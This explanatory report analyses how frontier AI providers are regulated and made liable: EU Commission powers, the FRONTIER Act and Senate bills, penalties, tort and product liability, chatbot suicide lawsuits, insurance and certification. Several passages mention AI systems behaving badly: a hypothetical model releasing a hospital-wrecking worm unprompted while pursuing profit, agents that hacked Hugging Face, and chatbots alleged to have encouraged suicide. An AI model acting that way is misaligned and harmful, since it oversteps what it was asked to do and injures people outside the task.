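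These procedures make an arbitrary order less likely than it was in June, but they are probably slower. Article 93 does not require a finished evaluation before every restriction, so the Commission could move quickly if it already had good evidence. The AI Office may first begin a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make promises from that dialogue binding. Anthropic made similar promises to get Fable back, but no statute made them binding.

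### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is among the most detailed of several proposals in Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9925. It would create duties for three sizes of company that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 operations. The bill's two financial tests cover the previous 36 months, and a company has to meet both.

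| Size | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Model reports and incident reports |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published framework, annual compliance audit, registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

This bill keeps the compute threshold and adds a spending test, whereas Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute replaces the threshold with a spending test. The bill therefore still doesn't cover a capable model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A laboratory that spent $5 billion but had almost no revenue would also avoid the framework and the audits, which apply only above a revenue threshold.

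The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, which California does not do. Every developer would have to report a critical incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger. Theft of model weights would count as a critical incident even if nobody was hurt. The bill also closes the gap for hackers, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with a cyber weapon that is not publicly available.

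In the annual audit, the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass. The licensed verifier judges whether the framework, and the company's practices generally, are good enough. It would report to Commerce and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to describe its response to the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier would have seven more days to give an opinion on whether that response was adequate.

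Under this standard, a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A hypothetical model that will bring $200 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage would pass a simple version of the test, because its expected damage is $100 billion. Many people would not accept a 1% chance of such a disaster, especially if the benefits went mostly to the company's customers. Nobody can estimate the benefits or the risk well, so verifiers would have a great deal of discretion.

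A very large developer would choose its own verifier from those that Commerce had licensed. Commerce could license only organisations independent of the AI industry. It would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned about the problem and the developer had not fixed it. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue a verifier only for death or serious injury from wilful misconduct, so a verifier that was merely careless would pay them no damages. This limit on liability may attract organisations that could never insure themselves against a catastrophe, but it leaves the threat of losing the licence as the main incentive for verifiers to be careful.

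The verification section does not itself require a company to carry out the verifier's recommendations, but Commerce would have to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. Commerce would also be able to suspend or restrict a model by emergency order if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could apply to particular people, uses or means of access. Federal officials could limit a model because of such a risk only through an emergency order, so another letter like Lutnick's would need a different justification.

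Anthropic's draft bill also relies on independent evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the result, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

### Federal law as a ceiling or a floor

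In July the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presented the FRONTIER Act as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The original text bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". States could still enforce general laws, regulate the people who use AI systems and protect children.

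On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that would make federal law a minimum standard. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), state laws more protective than the bill would survive, but the full new text was still unpublished ten days later. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the problem of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. California's 15-day reporting deadline is plainly weaker than a federal limit of 72 hours, but a state law that gave companies longer to report and covered more kinds of incident would be harder to compare.

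The technology industry wants one set of rules, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, based on the group's own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence against three laws that apply only to companies with very large models.

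The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by 18 November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If it does not pass before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control Congress but not the White House, and the law firm considers the scope and timing of any new law uncertain.

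Senator Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act with Senators Brian Schatz and Andy Kim. All three are Democrats, whereas the FRONTIER Act has bipartisan sponsors. PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* lists the bill among the efforts to strengthen federal regulation that followed industry leaders' warnings about rogue agents. According to Crowell & Moring, Warner has separately proposed a process for testing and verifying models, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

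Schatz also sponsors a bill with Chris Coons and the Republicans Katie Britt and James Lankford. It would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure duties on certain AI companies, according to Gold (2026), *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*.

### How much a penalty hurts

The table compares the two state laws with the AI Act and the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

| Law | Providers covered | Main duties | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Power to stop access |
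|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 operations; most duties only with revenue over $500 million | Published framework, model reports, quarterly risk summaries, incident reports within 15 days or 24 hours | State Attorney General | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same thresholds as California | Published framework, model reports, incident reports within 72 hours | State Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
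| EU, AI Act | All general-purpose models; extra duties if they pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary; with systemic risk, also testing, mitigation, incident reports and security | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| US, FRONTIER Act (bill) | Above 10^26 operations, in three sizes | Framework, audits, licensed verifier, incident reports within 72 or 24 hours | Commerce Department, federal and state Attorneys General | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million per day for defying an emergency order | Emergency orders |

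For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, a $1 million penalty equals 0.005% of turnover, or about 26 minutes' worth. A 3% fine equals $600 million, or about 11 days' worth.

The Californian penalty is small even compared with the cost of a short launch delay. Suppose the company's new model will bring in $10 billion a year, or about $1.1 million an hour. Delaying the launch by an hour to finish the transparency report could cost more than the largest penalty for a single late report. The real cost would be lower, because many customers would keep paying for the older model. The company might also fear bad publicity or an investigation more than the penalty, but the penalty alone gives a large provider little reason to wait.

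SB 53 does not explain how to count violations. A company that publishes a false risk summary, misses an incident deadline and ignores its framework has committed at least three, so the total could exceed $1 million. Reaching the European figure would take 600 violations, each fined at the maximum. The FRONTIER Act specifies that each day counts as a separate violation. At $1 million a day, a year-long breach would cost $365 million, or 1.8% of this company's turnover. Failing to register would cost only $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year.

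The maximum European fine is 3% of annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A start-up with €10 million in turnover could therefore, in theory, be fined more than it earned in a year. But the Commission must keep fines proportionate and consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, so a first fine for incomplete paperwork would probably be far below 3%.

Even the largest fine, $600 million, may cost the company less than a recall. If it earned $4 billion a year from one model in the EU, withdrawing the model for three months could cost it about $1 billion. But it would risk further fines if it kept refusing, and few companies with offices and customers in Europe would want an open conflict with the Commission. The FRONTIER Act relies less on fines. A court could order compliance, and anyone who wilfully violated an emergency order, including an executive, could personally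 face up to ten years in prison.

### Do disclosure duties control access?

SB 53 does not directly stop anyone from using a model. A provider can publish its transparency report at the same time as the model, and no official has to read it first. The report must describe any general restrictions on use, but the law does not require the provider to have any, or to verify its customers. A provider could truthfully report that its model is dangerous and available to any paying customer, and it would break the law only if this contradicted its own framework.

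Californian law requires a provider to comply with its own framework, which can turn a voluntary access policy into a legal duty. Suppose a framework promises that only vetted organisations will get a model's advanced cyber functions, as with Anthropic's Red Team Access. Opening those functions to everyone would then break the law, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. The provider could instead rewrite the framework and publish its reasons up to 30 days later. The law makes it harder to drop a safeguard quietly, but it also gives a cautious company a reason to promise as little as possible.

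Disclosure can also lead to control over access if the information reaches someone with the power to act. California's Office of Emergency Services can forward an incident report to the federal government, but it cannot restrict the model. In the EU, the Commission receives the information and can also restrict the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then issue an order.

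Americans for Responsible Innovation and other campaign groups made a similar argument in a September letter to the Senate (ARI, 2026). They argue that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards set by the government, not the companies, and they want mandatory, independent audits. California's legislators had already partly accepted the groups' argument in SB 53, whose findings acknowledge that safety will also depend on developers taking due care.

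The case for starting with disclosure rules is that officials who know little about frontier models will write bad standards for them. Hadfield's proposal for a register rests on the same premise. Fable gives this some support, because a shared method for reporting jailbreaks might have narrowed the dispute over Amazon's discovery before anyone sent a letter. But disclosure rules help in an emergency only if they cover it. A jailbreak that has hurt nobody would not normally be a critical incident under SB 53, so California would not have been entitled to a report about this one.

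Reporting duties also depend on what the company notices. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, and a company that monitors its models less will discover fewer incidents. This gives companies an incentive to monitor less, similar to the one the Prodigy ruling created. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers could reduce that incentive, because they would have access to a company's staff, records and systems and could look for incidents it had missed. Under SB 53, the state would mostly have to wait for a company to report itself or for an employee to come forward.

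## When must a provider pay for harm done with or by its model?

A person harmed by a model has to sue to get compensation, usually in tort, the mostly judge-made law on when one party must pay for injuring another. Tort law covers AI companies without any new statute. In the United States, a provider generally has to pay if it failed to take reasonable care and the failure foreseeably injured someone or damaged their property. Some courts also allow claims over a defective design. A provider that took reasonable care will rarely have to pay, although some scholars and campaigners want such providers to be liable for catastrophes.

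### Three kinds of claim

Suppose a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, wrecks a hospital's machines. A criminal might have written the worm with a hosted model's help, or a model that a user had told to make money might have released it as part of a plan nobody had asked for. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) discuss similar cases and think the developer could plausibly be liable in all of them.

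Negligence is the most general claim. Keith (2026) lists its usual elements in *Panel*, a report on a congressional discussion of rogue agents. The hospital would have to show that the provider owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused the hospital an injury the law recognises. The duty is easy to show, because everyone has a general duty to avoid carelessly injuring other people or damaging their property.

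The parties would mostly argue about whether the provider took enough precautions. Courts treat a breach of a safety statute, or of the industry's usual practice, as strong evidence of carelessness. If most providers vet customers before helping them write attack tools, as Anthropic and OpenAI do, a provider that helps anyone who pays will find it harder to show that it was careful. A voluntary access rule can therefore become close to a legal standard for other companies.

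In a product liability claim, the hospital would have to show that the model is a product, that it was defective and that the defect caused the damage. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe product liability, which lawyers sometimes call strict liability, as a mixture of strict liability and negligence. Someone hurt by a badly assembled ladder need not prove that the manufacturer was careless, but a claim that the whole design was unsafe often depends on whether the manufacturer could reasonably have chosen a safer one, which is much like negligence. In 2024, American courts most often held that software is not a product unless it comes inside a physical one.

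Full strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Courts consider how large the risk is, how far reasonable care can reduce it, and how common and valuable the activity is. Developing frontier models could conceivably qualify, but courts are reluctant to add to the list. They also usually stop applying the rule to a dangerous object once its maker has sold it or given it up. This restriction suits published weights better than a hosted model, which stays on the provider's servers.

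| Claim | If a criminal misused the model, the hospital must show | If the model acted unprompted, the hospital must show |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The provider could foresee such misuse, and reasonable safeguards would have prevented it | The provider could foresee such behaviour, and reasonable testing or safeguards would have prevented it |
| Product liability | The model is a product, and weak safeguards made it defective | The model is a product, and a defect led to the behaviour |
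| Abnormally dangerous activity | The activity qualifies, and the crime does not break the chain of causation | The activity qualifies and caused the damage |

### Misuse and unprompted action

A provider can argue that the criminal who misused its model caused the damage. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, the modern trend is for courts to accept this argument only if the misuse was unforeseeable. A frontier provider would struggle to argue that misuse was unforeseeable, since companies like Anthropic have publicly warned that their models can help attackers. But some courts have protected gun makers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, partly because the courts thought such liability would be bad for society. Each state has its own tort law, so a provider might win in one state and lose in another on the same facts.

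The hospital also has to show that the missing safeguard made a difference. If the criminal could have got an equally effective worm from an open-weight model, the provider can argue that the damage would have happened anyway. The availability of comparable models therefore weakens liability as well as gatekeeping.

When the model acts unprompted, there is no criminal to blame, but it is harder to show what the provider did wrong, because a claimant such as a hospital cannot easily find the mistake in months of training. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proposes that courts solve this with a malfunction doctrine like the one in product liability. If a model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fell short of the safety people could legitimately expect, the claimant could take the case to a jury without more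 evidence of carelessness.

A company cannot avoid liability by blaming the model. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) explains that a leading restatement of American agency law treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its website chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own wrong answer.

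By that reasoning, the user who told the model to make money may be liable as well. Providers also use contracts to shift the cost to their customers. According to Dickinson Wright, one of the largest providers has updated its commercial terms to make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. The hospital never agreed to those terms, so it can still sue the provider. A customer that accepted them, such as the software firm with the lease tool, is in a weaker position.

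The landlord who lost money through a forged lease would have a harder case to make than the hospital, because American courts limit negligence claims for financial loss when nobody was hurt and no property was damaged. Ramakrishnan would extend the provider's duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries, but only where the model behaved much like a human committing a serious wrong.

### The chatbot death cases

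The best-known American cases are about conversations with chatbots. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after long conversations with chatbots on Character.ai, an app where people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, as well as Google and its parent company. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets* (2026), she alleged that Character Technologies neither told his parents nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

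In May 2025 a federal judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* let most of the claims go ahead. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, such as a failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's replies as speech, but the judge was not prepared to accept this at such an early stage. The judge also let Garcia pursue Google, partly on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the product.

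The ruling made it easier for later claimants to argue that an AI service is a product. But the judge had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true. No jury tested them, because Character and Google agreed in early 2026 to settle her suit and several others. dpa-AFX's *Character.ai Files For Chapter 11 Bankruptcy* (2026) reports five settled cases.

OpenAI faces similar suits over ChatGPT. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine claim negligence and product liability. They allege that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but never stopped a conversation. If that figure is right, the company had the information it needed to intervene. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help, and that his death resulted at least partly from his misuse of the product.

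The parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, sued OpenAI in Los Angeles that November. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. An age check would not have helped him, so their case depends more on how the model talks to a distressed adult. In December the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old whose son killed her and then himself, sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had fed his delusions about her. Adams was not the user and had not accepted any terms of service, so her estate is in much the same position as the hospital.

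These suits probably changed who can use the products. Character stopped people under 18 from having back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots, and OpenAI introduced parental controls the month after the Raines sued. But both companies were also under pressure from politicians, regulators and the press, so the suits were not the only cause. The restrictions apply to a whole age group because a provider can estimate a customer's age much more easily than it can tell which teenagers are in danger.

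### Europe treats software as a product

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product however people get it, including through hosted access. If one company builds another's model into its tool, an injured person may be able to sue both, because the makers of defective components can also be liable. American courts are still deciding case by case whether software counts as a product.

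The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. If a hacker and a defect in the product both contributed to the damage, the hacker's part doesn't reduce what the maker owes.

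Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and loss of private property or data. A patient injured because the worm shut down a ward could claim if the model was defective. The hospital could not use the directive to recover the cost of its machines, and the landlord could not use it to recover lost rent. A company can usually defend itself by showing that scientific knowledge at the time was too limited for anyone to discover the defect. That defence could be important for frontier models, because their developers are often the first to see a new kind of failure.

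The European Commission proposed a companion law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who sue for fault under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had led to the system's output. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The hospital and the landlord therefore depend on national fault rules, which differ between member states.

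### The case for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to treat the development of advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable for the harm it causes. In negligence cases, courts mostly consider whether the defendant skipped some identifiable precaution, and rarely whether it should have released the model at all. For some risks, nobody yet knows a precaution that works, so a company could take all reasonable care and still expose other people to a large danger. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for any harm that results, which would give it a reason to delay a release or find a better safeguard.

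Ramakrishnan argues for negligence instead, partly because much of a model's value goes to people other than its provider. Suppose, with invented figures, that a carefully made model would bring society $10 billion in benefits and cause $3 billion in expected harm, but earn its provider only $2 billion. Under strict liability, the provider would expect to lose $1 billion and so would not release the model, even though society would gain $7 billion from its release. Under negligence, the careful provider would owe nothing and would release it. But the people who suffer the $3 billion in harm may not share in the benefits, and a negligence rule would leave them uncompensated.

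The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted two bills for American states to adopt. Under one of them, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a frontier developer would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm that its model causes. The bill defines such harm as at least 100 deaths, substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

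The bill would count separate deaths within a 12-month period toward the total. A hundred suicides in a year would therefore qualify if courts traced them to one company's chatbots, but Garcia, who sued over a single death, would have needed another kind of claim. If several developers had contributed to a model, the claimant could collect the whole sum from any of them. Cloud hosts, deployers and users independent of the developer would be exempt from the bill but still subject to other laws. A developer that published weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes from any use of them in the five years after publication.

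The bill makes developers liable for harm "caused by" a model and states that a model's autonomy is no defence. Except for models with published weights, it does not specify how a human criminal's use of the model affects the developer's liability. A developer could still argue that the criminal caused the harm, and courts would have to decide.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would also cover ordinary injuries, because it has no threshold of 100 deaths. It would treat every frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. To decide whether a model is defective, a court would consider the developer's testing, how well people could intervene and stop the model, its defences against jailbreaks, and access controls such as checking who is using the model and monitoring what they do. If a provider gave anonymous customers a model capable of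 writing worms, the hospital could use that as evidence of a defect. Unlike the catastrophe bill, this one would also cover distributors and deployers, who could have to pay for the whole harm if their own conduct was one of its proximate causes.

### When the company cannot pay

Claimants can collect only what a defendant can pay, and Character.AI may not be able to pay much. The company filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Investors had once valued it at over $1 billion. In its filing, the company estimated its assets and liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each, according to The News International's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to $20M disney asset sale*.

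Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character's intellectual property. In December another buyer won an auction for the app, the models and 21 million user accounts with a bid of $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Together the sales would raise $44.7 million, less than the lowest estimate of what the company owes, though it may have other assets. The court had not approved either sale by 3 December. State attorneys general oppose the sales and asked for the sale hearing to be delayed by a week, according to Geoghegan's *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (2026).

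Lawsuits were only one of Character.ai's problems. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, and its founders and core researchers had already left for Google. The bankruptcy shows how a model can outlast the company that owes the damages. American bankruptcy courts often let a buyer take assets free of most earlier claims. If that happens here, a new owner could keep the chatbots running while people with old claims share what remains of the old company.

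The prospect of bankruptcy can also make a company less careful. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, and a $300 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution would reduce the expected harm from $1 billion to $500 million, which is well worth the cost to society. But if the company has only $20 billion to lose, its own expected loss would fall from $200 million to $100 million. That saving is less than the cost of the precaution, so the company has no financial reason to take it.

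That calculation assumes strict liability, under which the company pays whether or not it was careful. Under negligence, a company that takes the precaution is not liable, so it saves twice as much as it would under strict liability. The table assumes that courts judge care accurately and would make a careless company pay for the whole loss.

| What the company has to lose | Its saving under strict liability | Its saving under negligence | Does it take the $300 million precaution? |
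|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $100 million | $200 million | No |
| $40 billion | $200 million | $400 million | Only under negligence |
| $100 billion | $500 million | $1 billion | Yes |

In this example, strict liability works only if the company has at least $60 billion at stake, while negligence requires only $30 billion. This is a good argument for negligence, but it depends on the court knowing whether the company took the precaution and whether it should have. The court may know neither when the kind of risk is new.

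Strict liability gives the company with $20 billion even less incentive to take a precaution that only limits the size of a disaster. If the precaution cost $300 million and cut the harm from $100 billion to $50 billion, without changing the 1% chance, it would again reduce expected harm by $500 million. The company would save nothing, because either disaster would bankrupt it.

Anthropic's reported $131 billion would put it beyond the bottom row of the table, although its suppliers would be competing for the same money. Courts may also award less than the full amount. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges sometimes limit a company's liability for very large harms because they consider enormous damages unfair.

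### Compulsory insurance

The usual response to Shavell's problem is to make companies insure against the harm they might cause. If the company in the example had to carry $100 billion of cover, and the insurer charged exactly the expected loss, the precaution would cut the premium from $1 billion to $500 million. The company would then spend $300 million on the precaution to save $500 million, even though it had only $20 billion of its own.

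This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company took the precaution. If it can't, it will charge the same premium either way, and the company will skip the precaution to save $300 million. The cover also has to be large enough. If the company had $20 billion of cover on top of its own $20 billion, taking the precaution would reduce its expected costs by only $200 million, so it still wouldn't spend the $300 million.

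Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes to base prices on, and Anthropic has warned investors that damages from one could be too large to insure. The panel that Keith reports on discussed a scheme modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, the American law on nuclear accidents, which requires operators of large reactors to buy about $500 million of private cover for each site. If an accident costs more, all the operators pay into a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law then caps their liability.

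A shared fund would give frontier companies a financial reason to monitor each other's safety practices, and there are few enough of them to do so. But a $16 billion fund would cover less than a sixth of a $100 billion disaster, and a cap at that level would give the company in the example even less reason to take the precaution. Neither of the Future of Life Institute's bills requires insurance, but the catastrophe bill extends liability to a parent company with day-to-day managerial authority over a developer's models. This makes it harder to keep assets out of claimants' reach by holding them in another company in the group.

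Weil suggests that courts add punitive damages to awards for smaller accidents, to make companies pay for the risk of catastrophes whose full damages no company could afford. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, and the same flaw has a one in ten chance of first causing a $100 million accident. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion. If a court would add $10 billion in punitive damages to the award for the smaller accident, the company's expected punitive damages would also be $1 billion, and a company with $20 billion could afford the award. But the court would have to estimate the odds of a disaster that had not happened, and American constitutional law makes courts wary of punitive damages many times larger than the actual harm. The method also fails if no smaller accident happens before the catastrophe.

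Compulsory insurance would affect access more directly than the threat of a lawsuit does. If no provider could release a model without cover, an insurer could require the provider to vet its customers, or refuse to insure the release. The insurer would then have much the same power as a licensing agency but would answer to its shareholders.

### Liability can discourage testing

A company's own safety research may be the best evidence against it. If Anthropic's researchers had found before release that a model could write effective worms, the hospital's lawyers could use the researchers' report to show that the danger was foreseeable. The Raine complaint uses the flagged messages in a similar way. Ramakrishnan therefore expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new and poorly understood risks. He finds this especially disturbing because society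 relies heavily on these companies to find such risks.

Legislators can weaken a developer's incentive to stay ignorant of its model's risks. Under the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, poor testing would itself be evidence of a defect. Developers would have to keep records of their tests and incidents for at least six years, and a court could infer that any records they failed to produce would have hurt their case. Pure strict liability would also weaken the incentive, since a developer would have to pay whether or not it knew of the risk. But the developer would still have a reason not to look for evidence that its model had caused a particular harm.

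These rules work best for tests that outsiders already know a careful company should run. A court cannot easily penalise a company for failing to look for a danger that nobody had thought of. Ramakrishnan concludes that no change to liability rules can adequately fix this, and that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to check, before anyone is harmed, how companies investigate and reduce risks. van der Merwe and colleagues likewise think that tort law should support regulation, not replace it. They add that most tort cases settle without making new law, and that reaching a final judgment can take years or even decades. By then, the frontier models of the day will be long out of date.

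### Protection from suit

Investors have a different complaint, that a long lawsuit might put a start-up out of business even if it won. This is close to Jeremy Howard's worry that only big companies could afford liability. The complaint is a good argument against making every small developer liable for every misuse. It has little relevance to the Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill, because a start-up that can fund a training run of more than 10^26 operations can also afford lawyers.

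One way to limit a developer's liability is to assign it to the professional who uses the model. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a 2025 federal bill unrelated to New York's RAISE Act, would protect developers from many civil claims over a model's mistakes when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used it for a client. The developer would have to publish information about the model's design, performance and limits. If a lawyer relied on Claude's mistaken reading of a lease, the client would normally sue the law office rather than Anthropic. That seems fair if the lawyer could have checked the lease, but less fair if nobody outside Anthropic could have detected the flaw.

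Ball proposed a broader exchange in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Government-licensed private bodies would set safety standards and certify developers who chose to join. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of the models. If a body lost its licence, the developers it had certified would lose this protection, which would give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers.

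California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, was a version of the same idea. Private organisations designated by the state's Attorney General would have certified models, and certification would have given developers a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage. This defence was broader than the one Ball's paper proposed because it was not limited to misuse by customers.

Certification addresses Ramakrishnan's worry about testing fairly well, because a company can show its results to the certifier without creating evidence for every future claimant. But people like the hospital's managers might find that a certified provider owed them nothing even though its safeguards had failed. Certification would also move control over access from juries to certifiers. A provider protected from misuse claims would have little financial reason to refuse a suspicious customer unless the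 certifier's standards required it.

### The Senate's proposals on civil and criminal liability

In the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, some senators moved in the opposite direction. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, told a hearing on 30 September that AI agents are products and that people who make them recklessly should pay for the damage. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes him as saying "if you break it, you pay for it".

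The bill he announced with the Democrat Chris Murphy on 1 October is narrower than that and would not impose strict liability. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the AI Agent Accountability Act would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack but failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. A developer with reasonable safeguards would not have to pay, however much damage its agent caused.

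The bill would close a gap in existing law. According to Dickinson Wright, hacking laws generally require intent or knowledge, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. The phrase "had reason to know" makes it riskier for a company to avoid testing its agents, since a court could decide that it ought to have known. Keith reports that members of the October panel warned against assuming criminal intent in a developer just because its agent broke the law. The bill's provisions on developers partly avoid that objection by focusing on missing safeguards, but prison is a severe penalty for misjudging what a court will later consider reasonable.

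Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin have also proposed the AI LEAD Act, which would class AI systems as products nationwide, according to Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). That would settle by statute the question that the judge in Garcia's case had to decide for one app. Hawley's GUARD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee passed unanimously in April, would ban AI companions for minors and impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots encourage minors to harm themselves. In the House, Trahan's CLAIM Act would let people sue the operators and developers of agents that hack, according to Crowell & Moring.

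All of these bills face political obstacles. Krishnan (2026) notes in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Hawley's position puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party. Even in the new Congress, a bill would probably need the signature of President Trump, who has resisted anything that might slow the industry, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

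If the Hawley–Murphy bill were to pass, injunctions might affect access more directly than its damages or prison terms. Federal and state attorneys general could sue to block operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence. They could ask a judge to stop an agent before it hurt anyone, and a company would have to obey the order even if it could never have paid for the harm.

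## What do a provider's board and executives answer for?

When a court orders a provider to pay for harm, the company pays, and its directors and executives ordinarily do not unless they personally took part in the wrong. Shareholders can sometimes make directors compensate the company for a disaster they chose to ignore, but such cases are hard to win, and an injured outsider such as the hospital cannot bring one. A board's decision to hold back a dangerous model therefore depends more on who appoints the directors, and what those people want, than on the threat of a lawsuit.

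### Whose interests directors must serve

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are Delaware companies, so Delaware law sets their directors' duties even though both have their headquarters in California. Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to their company and its shareholders. If they had no personal stake in a decision, informed themselves and acted in good faith, a court will rarely ask whether the decision was wise. Delaware also lets companies use their charters to protect directors from paying damages for mere carelessness, and most large companies do.

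In a shareholder suit against directors, harm to outsiders matters only when it costs the company something. Suppose the worm destroys $2 billion worth of hospital equipment and the hospitals win that amount from the company in court. Shareholders can then try to recover the $2 billion from the directors on the company's behalf, and anything they win goes to the company. If the hospitals lost, perhaps because the criminal could have used an open-weight model instead, the shareholders would have little to sue over, even though the same equipment had been destroyed.

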